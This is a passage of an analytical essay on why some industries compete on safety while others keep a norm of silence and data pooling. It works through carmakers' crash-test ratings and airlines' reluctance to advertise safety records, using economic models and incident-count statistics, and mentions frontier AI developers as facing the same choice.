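# When industries compete on safety and when they agree not to: cars, airlines, drugs, nuclear power, chemicals and frontier AI

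## Two ways an industry can treat safety, and four conditions behind the choice

Companies whose products can injure or kill people have to decide how safe to make them and whether to mention safety when competing for customers. Industries differ on the second decision, and carmakers do advertise safety. On 27 March Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced that its Hyundai, Kia and Genesis brands had won 16 awards from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit that crash-tests cars. The company named the winning models, and its safety chief called the group an industry leader in the awards programme.

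Airlines issue nothing comparable about their accident records. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the transport economist Ian Savage (2012) considered safety arguably the most important quality of a flight, yet observed that airlines usually do not even allude to how their safety records compare with their rivals'. They readily point out that flying as a whole gets safer every decade, or that it is safer than driving.

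In safety competition, firms try to win customers by being safer than their rivals and showing it. Under a non-competition safety norm, firms share an understanding that they will not market their safety against one another and will exchange safety information. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents that run on them, face the same choice.

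### Silence, sameness and pooling

Airlines do not advertise their relative safety, their safety records look much alike, and they pool safety data. These three facts are easy to confuse, but each can be true of an industry without the others.

William Voss (2010), in *Gentlemen's Agreement*, a column he wrote as president of the Flight Safety Foundation, described a long-standing understanding among airlines not to "speak ill of another's safety efforts". He added that some airlines clearly maintain a higher level of safety than others, so their silence doesn't mean they are equally safe. Savage cites statistical work in which peer airlines in the same region and market segment have indistinguishable records. Both can be right, because crashes are so rare that two airlines with quite different risks can have the same record for years. Indistinguishable records may or may not reflect similar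 risks.

Sameness does not require silence either. Several carmakers can win the same award in the same year, and each of them will advertise it.

Pooling safety information requires its own arrangements, even when companies already avoid talking about one another's safety. Voss says airlines had always done so, but they and their US regulator were still working out how to exchange data in 2024. According to the regulator, the FAA (2024), its administrator called airline chief executives to a meeting in February 2024 partly to find ways of sharing safety information.

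When the law restricts safety claims, firms' silence about safety is not evidence of a norm. Caswell (1998), in *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food*, found that governments had frequently discouraged voluntary safety claims on food, in some cases because officials thought such claims inherently deceptive. Bacteria levels, for instance, can change after a product leaves the plant. Where American regulators allowed some claims, firms competed on safety. In April 1996 Michael Foods of Minneapolis began test-marketing eggs that it had pasteurised in the shell against *Salmonella*, at a suggested $1.39 a dozen when ordinary large eggs averaged $0.85, and competitors followed.

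A firm may also keep quiet about safety because it has concluded on its own that customers would not believe a safety claim or would not pay for it. If every firm reaches that conclusion separately, the result looks the same as an agreement. Telling the two apart requires testimony from insiders, such as Voss's, or an episode in which one firm started competing on safety and the others objected. Even a real agreement tends to be loose. In many industries, antitrust law forbids a central body from controlling and punishing member firms, so self-regulation has to rest on voluntary cooperation (Barnett and King 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

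### What buyers can see

Whether a safety claim can win customers depends on what customers can check. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before purchase, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

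*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two meanings the term has since acquired. Some economists use it for cases where the buyer does not know what he needs, like a driver whose mechanic may have replaced a working part. Others use it for cases where the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it, like a shopper who pays extra for organic carrots. Safety is closer to the second meaning, because a passenger who lands safely has learned almost nothing about whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten million.

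Savage nonetheless classes aviation as a search good, because crashes are public knowledge and even someone who has never flown can look them up. He concedes that passengers cannot assess the probability of a crash on each trip, and that the information is hard to interpret. The choice between the two arrangements depends on observability, which is how well a buyer can judge a product's safety before buying it. Public records add little to observability if nobody can interpret them, but labels and ratings can increase it. Caswell notes that truthful labelling turns a credence attribute into a search attribute. Crash-test ratings do this for the safety of a car body, much as organic certificates do for the way food was grown.

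Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as his example to work out what can happen when buyers cannot see quality at all. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, owners will sell only the cars they value at less than *p*, so the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers know this and will pay at most 1.5 times that average, or 0.75*p*. They refuse to pay *p*, so the price falls and owners of the better cars withdraw them. The same thing happens at each lower price until no cars sell.

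A milder form of the argument matters more for safety. When buyers judge each seller by the average of a group, a seller who improves his own goods raises the average slightly, but most of the return goes to the rest of the group. A firm that spends money on safety that nobody can see is in this position. Voss described this pattern among airlines, where the leading ones go far beyond the regulatory minimum until a competitor does only the minimum and threatens to undercut them.

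Akerlof also listed institutions that counter the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, licensing sets a minimum standard, and brand names let disappointed customers punish the seller. Brand names work poorly against rare accidents, because even a dangerous firm satisfies nearly all its customers.

Proving its quality would seem an easier option for a good seller. If proof costs nothing, the safest firm publishes its proof. The next safest then looks worse than it is, so it publishes too, and so on until only the worst firm gains from silence and customers know it. Economists call this unravelling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) examines why it so often fails to happen. The economists Hotz and Xiao offer one answer. Where products differ in several respects and customers differ in their tastes, better information can make customers more willing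 to switch. That intensifies price competition and lowers profits, so even a high-quality firm may prefer not to disclose its quality.

### Why firms should want to differ

Savage's chapter contains a simple model in which silence is a puzzle. Two firms sell the same trip. Firm H completes it without an incident with probability SH and charges pH. Firm L is less safe, with probability SL, and charges the lower price pL. Write θ for the amount of money at which a particular buyer values avoiding an incident, and *v* for what the trip itself is worth to that buyer. Flying with H is then worth *v* − θ(1 − SH) − pH, and flying with L is worth *v* − θ(1 − SL) − pL. Setting the two equal gives the dividing line. The buyer picks the safer firm when

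θ > (pH − pL) / (SH − SL)

that is, when avoiding an incident is worth more to the buyer than the extra price divided by the extra safety. Some invented numbers show how this behaves when risks are small. Suppose the safer ticket costs $10 more and cuts the chance of a fatal crash from two in ten million to one in ten million. Only a buyer who values avoiding the crash at more than $100 million will take it. If the safer ticket costs $1 more, the threshold drops to $10 million.

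Buyers differ in θ, so both firms can find customers. The firms choose their safety levels first and their prices afterwards. If they choose the same level of safety, price is all they have left to compete on, and they cut it until neither makes a profit. If they choose different levels, each has customers who prefer it and both can charge more than their costs. With buyers' valuations spread evenly between θmin and θmax (Savage sets the width of that range at one), and with c(S) as the cost of carrying a passenger at safety level S, the safer firm's price settles at

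pH = [2c(SH) + c(SL) + (2θmax − θmin)(SH − SL)] / 3

The last term grows with the gap in safety between the two firms. The other firm's price has a similar term, and Savage concludes that the two firms should differ in safety as much as they can.

This requires buyers to differ in how much they value safety. The most safety-minded buyer has to value it roughly twice as much as the least safety-minded, or the less safe firm loses money and leaves. Savage knew of no study that had measured this variation among air passengers, but inferred that it exists from the cars people buy and whether they wear bicycle helmets. More importantly, buyers have to be able to tell which firm is safer, and he argues that with mainstream airlines they mostly cannot.

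In the model, a firm has reason to spend on safety even if its customers are oblivious to it. Its expected safety cost per flight is what it spends on prevention plus the chance of a crash multiplied by D, the damages the firm itself would bear. Up to a certain point, an extra dollar of prevention saves more than a dollar of expected damages, so a sensible firm will spend at least up to that point. This minimum rises as D rises.

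### The four conditions

Together these arguments suggest looking at whether buyers can observe safety, whether incidents are frequent and comparable enough to rank firms, how much rivals depend on the same infrastructure and suppliers, and who pays for harm.

High observability favours safety competition, for the reasons in Savage's model. Low observability removes the reward for being safer and makes each firm's fortunes depend on its rivals' conduct as well as its own. Barnett and King describe a reputation commons, a term from earlier work by King, Lenox and Barnett for a reputation that all the firms in an industry share because outsiders do not tell them apart. In such an industry, one firm's accident causes spillover, meaning harm to its rivals through lost demand, lower share prices or new rules. Barnett and King give the example of contaminated spinach from a few producers, which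 hurt sales of all salad products. Spillover can occur even when outsiders know who was at fault, because regulators often find it easier to write one rule for a whole industry.

A firm in a reputation commons has a stake in the safety of its worst competitor. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, treats industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its level depends on the poorest contributor. This gives firms a motive to share safety information with rivals and to avoid frightening customers away from the product altogether, but each firm would still prefer that the others did the work.

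Frequent and comparable incidents also favour competition. Ranking firms requires the number of incidents per unit of exposure (flights, miles or, for an AI agent, tasks), and every firm must define and count incidents in the same way. When incidents are rare, nobody can rank the firms, and each firm has too few incidents of its own to learn much from. Rivals' data then becomes useful, so rare incidents favour pooling data as well as silence.

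Shared dependence, the reliance of rival firms on the same infrastructure, suppliers or components, usually favours pooling. A firm that finds a crack in a bought-in part can expect its rivals to have the same part, and a rival may find the next fault. A firm also can't claim an advantage from a component that its competitors buy from the same factory. But shared dependence can also favour competition. If the common parts are equally safe everywhere, any remaining difference in safety comes from the firm's own work and is easier to credit to it. A firm that builds its own alternative can also advertise that it kept running when a common fault stopped everyone else. The effect depends largely on how much of the total risk comes from the common parts.

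Who pays for harm can also push an industry either way. A firm that pays for its own accidents has a larger D, so it gains from being safer whether or not customers notice, and if they do notice, it can also compete on safety. Dulleck and colleagues tested liability in a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what quality each buyer needed and buyers did not. The experimenters varied liability (whether sellers had to supply sufficient quality), verification (whether buyers could check what they had received), reputation (whether buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds) and competition (whether buyers could choose among sellers). Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while verification had at best a minor effect and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient,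 because sellers often supplied too little quality. This is a reason to doubt that competition alone will protect buyers who cannot judge what they get. However, sellers under liability in this experiment could not break the rule, whereas a real firm pays only after an accident and a lawsuit, if at all.

Liability also gives firms a reason to keep quiet about safety. After an accident, a plaintiff can use a firm's safety advertising against it and demand the incident reports it shared with rivals. Caswell lists tort liability, the law of compensation for injury, as one reason food companies had been reluctant to market their products on safety. Heavy liability may therefore make products safer but also lead firms to advertise safety less and, unless the law protects shared data, to share fewer incident reports.

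Some of the harm may fall on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. The θ in Savage's model covers only the buyer's own loss from an incident, so a buyer who cares only about his own risk won't pay extra to protect bystanders, however well informed he is. Savage includes compensation for people on the ground in D. The pressure on a firm to prevent third-party harm therefore has to come mainly from courts and regulators, or from rivals who fear the spillover.

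### How many incidents it takes to rank two firms

"Frequent enough" can be given a number. If two firms with equal exposure are equally safe, each new incident is as likely to happen at one as at the other, like the toss of a fair coin. If one firm's true rate is twice the other's, two-thirds of the incidents will tend to happen there. The number of incidents needed to tell the firms apart is therefore the number of tosses needed to tell a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one.

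The answer depends on how often one is willing to be wrong. Under the usual standards, a researcher accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two firms that are equally safe, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference that is real. The required number of incidents is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]², with p = 2/3

which comes to about 68 at the two firms together. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 encode the two standards, the terms they multiply measure how far luck scatters the results, and the denominator is the size of the tilt away from an even split. With 68 incidents one would expect about 45 at the worse firm and 23 at the better one. A split of 42 to 26 looks lopsided, but it falls just short of ruling out luck.

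Detecting a threefold difference between two firms' incident rates takes only about 29 incidents. Smaller differences take more, about 194 incidents when one firm's rate is one and a half times the other's and nearly 3,500 when it is 10% higher. The count also changes when exposure is unequal. If a small firm has a tenth of the combined exposure and twice the rate of its large rival, detecting the difference takes about 124 incidents.

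If two firms have ten incidents a day between them, they pass 68 within a week. At two incidents a year, they would need 34 years to reach 68, and by then their equipment, staff and managers would have changed, so the comparison would no longer describe the firms as they are.

These calculations account only for chance. They also make the strong assumptions that incidents occur independently and that both firms count the same things under similar conditions. *Airline Safety*, an analysis of fatal accidents at 58 major airlines, devotes much of its work to finding sensible measures of safety and to differences between airlines that could make a direct comparison of their rates misleading. Counts of minor incidents and near misses reach 68 much sooner, but they depend on what each firm chooses to report, so the firm that reports most carefully may look the most dangerous.

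## Cars: crash-test ratings that buyers can use

Carmakers have not always competed on safety, though Ford tried to with its 1956 models, which came with a package it called Lifeguard Design. Every car had door latches that were less likely to burst open and a steering wheel meant to soften the blow to the driver's chest. Customers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

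One year's sales were not enough to support such a broad conclusion. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign. And customers who wanted a safer car in 1956 had only Ford's word that its cars were safer, because nobody published comparisons of how well different makes protected people in a crash. Ford's disappointing sales could mean that buyers didn't care about safety, or that they cared but couldn't tell which cars were safer.

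### Outsiders start crashing cars

The first US federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968, but carmakers couldn't stand out by advertising that they met standards every car had to meet. In 1978 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), launched its New Car Assessment Program, which crash-tested cars and published the results so that buyers could compare models. The program later converted the results into star ratings.

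The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers founded in 1959, began its own tests in 1995. According to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), the aim was to push designs beyond what federal standards and tests required. NHTSA's first test simulated two identical cars colliding head-on across the full width of their fronts. In the IIHS test, only 40% of the car's front width took the impact, so a smaller part of the structure had to absorb the crash.

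Euro NCAP followed in 1997. *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010) reports that by 2010 seven governments, the European Commission, and motoring and consumer groups across the EU backed it. Carmakers at first protested that no car could earn four stars under its criteria, but Volvo's S40 did so within months. These programmes put pressure on carmakers only by influencing what people buy, since none of them can keep a car off the market.

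### From wrecked car to award

IIHS usually buys the car from a dealer, so the maker cannot prepare a special one. Car insurers provide all of its funding, which Schumacher and colleagues put at $600 million over the years. Insurers pay for much of the injury and damage that crashes cause, so they gain when cars protect people better. IIHS also issues some ratings without crashing a car itself, either by checking and accepting the maker's own test data or by applying an existing rating to a model with the same structure.

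*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes how IIHS turned the results of its original side test into a rating. A 1,500 kg barrier strikes the parked car at 50 km/h. Engineers measure how far the pillar between the front and rear doors has moved towards the driver's seat, and instruments in the dummies record the forces on the head, neck, torso and pelvis. IIHS rates each measurement good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A body region gets the rating of its worst measurement, so a low force on one rib cannot make up for a high force on another. IIHS then uses a system of demerits to combine the ratings for the four body regions and the car's structure into a single side rating.

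IIHS also gives an award, Top Safety Pick, based on its ratings. To earn it in 2018, a car needed a good rating in five crash and seat tests, acceptable headlights and an advanced system for preventing front crashes. For 2019, IIHS also required an acceptable result in a passenger-side crash test. Buyers can check whether a car has the award without knowing these criteria.

Car buyers can compare safety because people created ratings for it, and those ratings have to be maintained. IIHS has to keep making its tests harder, because a rating that every car earns no longer helps anyone choose. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022, when virtually all vehicles were rated good and federal rules were nearly as strict.

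### Whether ratings sell cars

Survey evidence on how much buyers care about safety is mixed. In McCartt and Wells's 2010 survey of 928 American drivers, 86% called safety very important in choosing a vehicle. But when interviewers asked an open question about what they would look for, only 21% mentioned safety, while 43% mentioned fuel economy. Most had seen crash-test information, but only 14% could name the rating of the car they drove. The survey also found the kind of difference between buyers that Savage's model requires, with 92% of women and 79% of men calling safety very important.

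Purchases are better evidence. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used Texas vehicle registrations from 2014 to 2019 to estimate how a Top Safety Pick award affects sales. Cars that do well in crash tests may also be better made or less attractive, so simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading. The economists therefore used the fact that IIHS changes the award criteria each year. An unchanged car with poor headlights but otherwise excellent results could win in 2017 and lose in 2018, when headlights began to count. To isolate the award's effect, Duong and Scott held each car's individual test results constant and compared models of the same make in the same city and year.

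They found that the award raises demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. The standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 22%. As a check, they applied earlier years' criteria to the same cars, and those outdated awards had no significant effect on sales. A rougher analysis using NHTSA's five-star ratings gave an effect of similar size.

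Duong and Scott point out that part of the 11% comes from makers and dealers promoting the award, so the figure doesn't isolate how buyers react to information alone. That doesn't matter for whether firms compete on safety, because promoting a safety award is itself a way of competing.

IIHS's own surveys of dealers produced more striking numbers, but the evidence is weaker. On 14 August 2012, IIHS announced that the Volvo S60 was one of two cars out of 11 to get a good rating in a new, harsher front test. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, reported that sales of the S60 rose 41% from the week before the announcement to the week after.

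However, sales were low in the week before the announcement. Among the 156 dealers who gave figures for all four weeks of the survey, S60 sales went from 317 to 261, then to 329 in the week of the announcement and 369 in the week after. From the first week to the last, S60 sales rose 16%, while total Volvo sales fell by about 10%. The first week may have been unusually good, since it included the end of July and dealers often push to meet monthly targets. The S60's share of Volvo sales rose from 30% to 39%, which suggests that the rating helped. But the survey didn't include rival makers' sales for comparison, and four weeks are too few to show how much sales normally vary.

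The next survey, Cicchino's *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (2013), compared two models that IIHS had rated in the same test in May 2013, the Subaru Forester (good) and the Jeep Patriot (poor). Forester sales rose 14% the following week, while Patriot sales fell 2%. But sales of all Subarus rose 11% and sales of all Jeeps rose 1%, so each model differed from its brand by only three percentage points. The good rating may have raised sales across the Subaru brand, or they may have risen that week for other reasons. Both surveys also relied on dealers to remember what customers had said about crash tests, and the interviewers were asking on behalf of IIHS, which runs those tests. IIHS's president, Adrian Lund, concluded in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) that "safety sells". The Texas registrations are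 better evidence for this than the dealer surveys, but they suggest a smaller effect than the Volvo figure does.

### How soon deaths can rank models

A crash test predicts how well a car will protect people. There are enough cars and fatal crashes to check these predictions against real deaths. About every three years, IIHS publishes the number of drivers killed per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year). It takes the death counts from a federal database of fatal crashes rather than from carmakers.

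The average driver death rate from 2021 to 2024 was 37 for 2023 models and their close equivalents, according to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026). The Kia Rio had the highest rate, at 170, and six models had a rate of zero.

By the counting rule, about 68 deaths across two models with equal exposure are usually enough to detect a twofold difference in risk. At an average of 37 deaths per million vehicle years, 68 deaths correspond to about 1.8 million vehicle years, or 920,000 for each model. Suppose each model sells 300,000 cars a year. IIHS starts counting a car in the calendar year after its model year, so each model accumulates 300,000 vehicle years in the first year of counting and 600,000 in the second, or 900,000 in total. About two years of counting is therefore enough to tell two popular cars apart. Two models that each sell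 30,000 a year would have only about 22 deaths between them after four years, and by then a redesign may have made the comparison obsolete.

Four years of death records can reveal a large difference between two car models, but not a small one. IIHS's *Small cars, big problem* (2020) gives exposure and margins of error for each model. The Toyota Camry had a death rate of 34 (95% range 28 to 41) and the Nissan Altima had 59 (49 to 68), so the ranges do not overlap. These rates imply about 310 deaths in the two cars over four years, and detecting a gap that large takes only about 106. The Honda Accord had the same rate as the Camry, but four years of deaths are far too few to reveal a 10% difference between them.

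The low-selling Volkswagen Golf had a rate of zero, but over only about 108,000 vehicle years of exposure. An average car would have had about four deaths in that exposure, and the Golf's range ran up to 34. No model with a rate of zero in that release repeated it in either of the next two. High rates have been more persistent. The Kia Rio and Kia Forte were among the worst models in the 2020 release, in IIHS's *Latest driver death rates highlight dangers of muscle cars* (2023) and in the 2026 release.

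A firm ranking of death rates is still not a firm ranking of cars, because people who choose different cars drive differently. IIHS makes a partial correction, set out in IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026). It multiplies the raw rate by

(1 + 1.48*P*) / 1.30

where *P* is the share of women aged 25 to 64 among the drivers killed in that model. If 40% of them were women of that age, the rate goes up by about 22%. If none were, it goes down by about 23%. The purpose is to stop a car from looking safe merely because careful people buy it. The correction leaves out speed, annual mileage and much else. IIHS itself attributes the high rates of sports and muscle cars mainly to the way people drive them.

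Death rates also arrive late. In September 2026 IIHS named the 2027 Kia Telluride among the latest winners of Top Safety Pick+, its higher award, but the newest death rates it had published were for 2023 models. IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model* says older figures are good predictors if the maker has not redesigned the car. Buyers of a new design have only the tests to go on.

Death records show that drivers of higher-rated cars are less likely to die in crashes. Duong and Scott's estimates imply that a Top Safety Pick lowers a driver's chance of dying in a two-car collision by roughly 16%. Schumacher and colleagues cite earlier IIHS work in which drivers of cars rated good in the side test had a 70% lower risk of death in side crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. They estimate that improvements in the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. That total comes from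 the institute's own researchers and assumes that the share of cars rated good would otherwise have stayed at its level when each test began. They tried to separate out the effects of airbags and federal rules, but other causes probably saved some of those lives.

### What a maker owes for a badly protecting car

Until the late 1960s, American courts disagreed about whether a carmaker could be liable for injuries in a crash that the car had not caused. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that carmakers had no duty to design for collisions because collisions were not the purpose of a car. In 1968 another appeals court took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors*, a case about a steering column that had struck a driver's head in a head-on collision. The court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect the people inside because crashes are foreseeable. Courts in most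 other states adopted this reasoning.

Under this doctrine, the maker pays only for the extra injury that a defective design causes. If a crash would have broken a driver's leg in a properly designed car but killed him in this one, the maker is liable for the difference between the two injuries. Whoever caused the crash is liable for causing it, usually through an insurer. A car can also protect its occupants less well than the best of its rivals without being legally defective, and then the maker owes nothing for the lives a better design would have saved. In Savage's model, *D* is therefore well above zero but far below the full harm. Ratings give makers a reason to improve safety beyond what the courts require.

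Crash-test ratings may also reduce the legal risk of advertising safety, because a company that announces an award, as Hyundai did, is reporting another organization's finding.

### Designing for the test

Firms that compete on a rating will improve whatever the rating measures. The harsher front test that IIHS introduced in 2012 ran only a quarter of the car's front into a barrier, always on the driver's side. Some makers added bracing on that side alone, as The Truth About Cars' *Safety Dance* recounts, and one popular Japanese crossover that was good on the driver's side turned out to be poor on the passenger's. Passengers could not have discovered the difference by looking at the car, and the rating did not cover it until IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017.

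The bands create a similar problem, because a car that just reaches "good" gets the same rating as one that far exceeds it, so the maker gains nothing in the ratings from going further. Liu and colleagues built a continuous safety score from crash measurements and fatality records, and simulated what people would buy if they could see it. In the simulation, buyers moved to safer models and deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. The simulation assumed that makers would not change their cars. Makers just below a threshold might spend less on safety if the threshold disappeared, and Liu and colleagues argue only that this cut would have to be large to cancel the gain.

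Ratings also can't be compared across cars of different sizes. In IIHS's front tests, each car hits a barrier under its own weight, which is like hitting a car of the same weight. A small car and a large pickup can both be rated good, yet people in the small car will fare worse if the two collide. In the 2026 figures, the driver death rate is 158 for minicars and 24 for very large pickups.

Recall duties and concealed defects are a separate matter, since a crash test of a new car would not reveal a part that fails years later.

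### Safety at someone else's expense

Buyers pay for their own protection, and some ways of protecting them endanger other people. Since its 2023 release, IIHS has also counted the drivers of other vehicles who die in crashes with each model. Very large pickups have a rate of 110 other-driver deaths per million vehicle years, more than four times the rate for their own drivers. The two-wheel-drive Ford F-150 SuperCrew is among the safest vehicles for its own drivers, with a rate of 7, and among the most dangerous to other drivers, with a rate of 99. Factors other than weight also affect these rates. The other-driver rate is 94 for the two-wheel-drive Volkswagen Atlas and 13 for the four-wheel-drive version, and much of that difference must be due to chance or to who drives them and where.

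Duong and Scott isolated the effect of weight by studying the other vehicle in a collision, which a driver does not choose. Each additional 1,000 pounds in that vehicle raised a driver's chance of dying by 0.034 percentage points, or about 31% of the baseline. Earlier research they cite found that people buy large vehicles partly because they feel safer in them. Each buyer who does so gives everyone else a reason to do the same, which is the "arms race" in their title.

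Current ratings stay out of that race because they ignore weight. Duong and Scott asked what would happen if IIHS included it, which would give buyers a more accurate picture of their own risk. In the simplest version of their calculation, the new rating would be

old rating + (γ/δ)(*w* − *w̄*)

where *w* is the car's weight in thousands of pounds and *w̄* the average on the road. The effect of 1,000 pounds on the chance of death is γ, at 0.034 percentage points, and the effect of a Top Safety Pick is δ, at 0.018. An extra 1,000 pounds would therefore count for as much as 1.9 awards. Since one award raises demand by 11%, the extra weight would raise it by about 20%.

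Heavier purchases would then raise the average weight, and in a fuller version of the model, a higher average makes heavier vehicles even more attractive. If the average vehicle gained 100 pounds, buyers would choose vehicles about 7 pounds heavier. New vehicles would stay heavier than those already on the road, which would harm people in the older, lighter ones. Duong and Scott put that harm at $213 million a year, or about 20 deaths at the $10.7 million they assign to a life.

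Those figures are for a hypothetical rating, and they are imprecise. The standard errors on the added demand for weight are more than half the size of the estimates, so the true effect could be zero. But the mechanism requires only that buyers want to survive a crash and that a rating accurately shows which cars make survival more likely. Makers would then compete by selling heavier cars as safer, and people who bought them would be better protected but more dangerous to anyone they hit.

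## Airlines: why carriers do not advertise being safer

Airlines of the 1930s and 1940s advertised their safety records because people were afraid to fly, with good reason. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929. The same rate among today's far larger number of passengers would mean about 7,000 deaths a year, according to *Why safety isn't safe*, a Fly the Branded Skies blog post on the history of airline advertising. A marketing professor wrote in 1942 that fear kept far more people off planes than cost, the next most common reason.

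Airlines advertised safety less as flying became routine. In April 1967 Pacific Air Lines, a small American carrier, ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that spoke frankly about the fear of flying. The comedian Stan Freberg wrote it. Within days the airline's marketing vice-president and its advertising director had lost their jobs. Pan Am was still calling itself the safest and most secure airline in the late 1980s, when a bomb on its Flight 103 killed 270 people. *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) quotes a security expert who thinks that attack finally persuaded airlines to stop boasting about safety.

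### Companies that broke the silence

Voss's column is one insider's claim that airlines have an understanding. The treatment of companies that ignored it is further evidence. In 1999, when Airbus was losing sales of its four-engine A340 to Boeing's twin-engine 777, it published an advertisement showing an A340 over a stormy ocean and telling readers that above the Pacific they would want to be "in the middle of four engines". The airlines it hoped to sell to reacted badly, according to *The Aviation Industry Can’t Give In to the Temptation to Compete* (2020), a Slate article by the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia. Gordon Bethune, who ran Continental Airlines, told Airbus that the advertisement made Continental less likely to trust its products. Airbus withdrew it, tried the milder slogan "4 engines 4 long haul" three years later, and met the same reaction.

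Airlines can judge an engine's reliability much better than passengers can, so ignorance does not explain their objections. Continental flew the 777 and might have lost passengers who believed Airbus.

Not every airline followed the understanding. Virgin Atlantic painted the slogan on its A340s, and its chairman, Richard Branson, said surveys showed that passengers preferred four engines for an Atlantic crossing. *Time to paint over a slogan, VS* (tommy777, 2007), a post on a frequent-flyer forum, reproduces a January 2007 column in which the Seattle reporter James Wallace urged Branson to paint over the slogan. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had just relaxed its limits on how far twin-engine jets could fly from an airport. It noted that engines on such flights now shut down less than half as often as in the 1980s. Airlines had ordered 154 twin-engine 777s and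 only 15 A340s in 2005, so these informed buyers had mostly rejected the safety claim.

Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, wanted to end the industry's custom of staying silent about safety. In 1991 he mocked the idea that airlines could compete on ham sandwiches but that "it's not nice to talk about the quality of airline maintenance". He said American had already sketched a commercial to run if the FAA ever published safety figures for individual airlines. American had no such official comparison to advertise, and it never made the commercial.

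### Which of Savage's conditions fail

Savage's prediction that airlines should differ widely in safety depends partly on passengers having varied tastes. The other conditions he lists are less likely to hold.

Passengers need to know how risky flying is and which airlines are riskier. They tend to overestimate the risk of flying, because people exaggerate rare and dramatic causes of death. In a 1978 study of 30 common risks, commercial aviation had the highest score for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. In the model, dread corresponds to a high θ, so passengers as a group want a great deal of safety. Savage suggests this may help explain why flying is so safe even though no airline markets itself as safer than its competitors.

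Passengers have very little to go on when comparing airlines' safety. Figures on engine shutdowns and pilot errors are hard to obtain and interpret, and airlines don't generally publish details of their training and maintenance. Good service is an uncertain guide to safety. Researchers found no link between service complaints and safety incidents at nine large US airlines from 1991 to 1997, though they did find one at 21 regional carriers.

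Passengers also have to act sensibly on what they know. Some will assume that a crash won't happen to them and notice only a safer airline's higher fare.

Airlines can soften price competition by differing in ways that passengers find easier to compare, such as schedules, legroom and frequent-flyer schemes. They therefore have less need to differ in safety.

The model also assumes that an airline can choose its level of safety. In practice, an airline chooses how much to spend on training, maintenance and other precautions, without knowing exactly what accident rate will result. Savage draws on the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An airline can add defences, but it can't tell customers how much safer each one makes a flight.

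Finally, some passengers might accept a riskier flight for a lower fare, but regulators set minimum safety standards that stop airlines from offering one.

Several of these conditions also fail for cars. Cars have to meet minimum standards, makers compete on many other features, and drivers may believe that they won't crash. But buyers and firms can know more about the safety of a car than of an airline, because one car's crash-test result holds for every car of that model. Much of an airline's safety depends on how its pilots, mechanics and managers work from day to day, and nobody has a comparable test for that.

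### How long a comparison would take

Savage quotes the statistician Arnold Barnett's estimate that in the safest countries, mostly the traditional rich ones, the risk of death was about 1 in 14 million per flight between 2000 and 2007. Suppose one airline has fatal accidents at that rate and another at twice that rate. By the counting rule, telling them apart takes about 68 accidents between them. The number of flights each airline has to make is

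68 ÷ (1/14,000,000 + 2/14,000,000) ≈ 317 million

A very large airline makes about a million flights a year, so the comparison would take about 317 years. Barnett's figure is a passenger's risk of death, which is somewhat lower than the fatal accident rate because some passengers survive fatal accidents. Even if accidents were three times as frequent, the comparison would take more than a century. Under the same rule, about two years of deaths were enough to distinguish two popular car models.

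Airlines can be compared much faster on minor events, which are more common than crashes. Suppose pilots at one airline approach the runway too fast once in every 1,000 flights, and pilots at another do so twice as often. At these invented rates, about 23,000 flights by each airline would be enough to detect the difference. An airline with a million flights a year flies that many in little more than a week. Airlines record such events, but passengers never see the data.

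### What a crash costs the airline and its rivals

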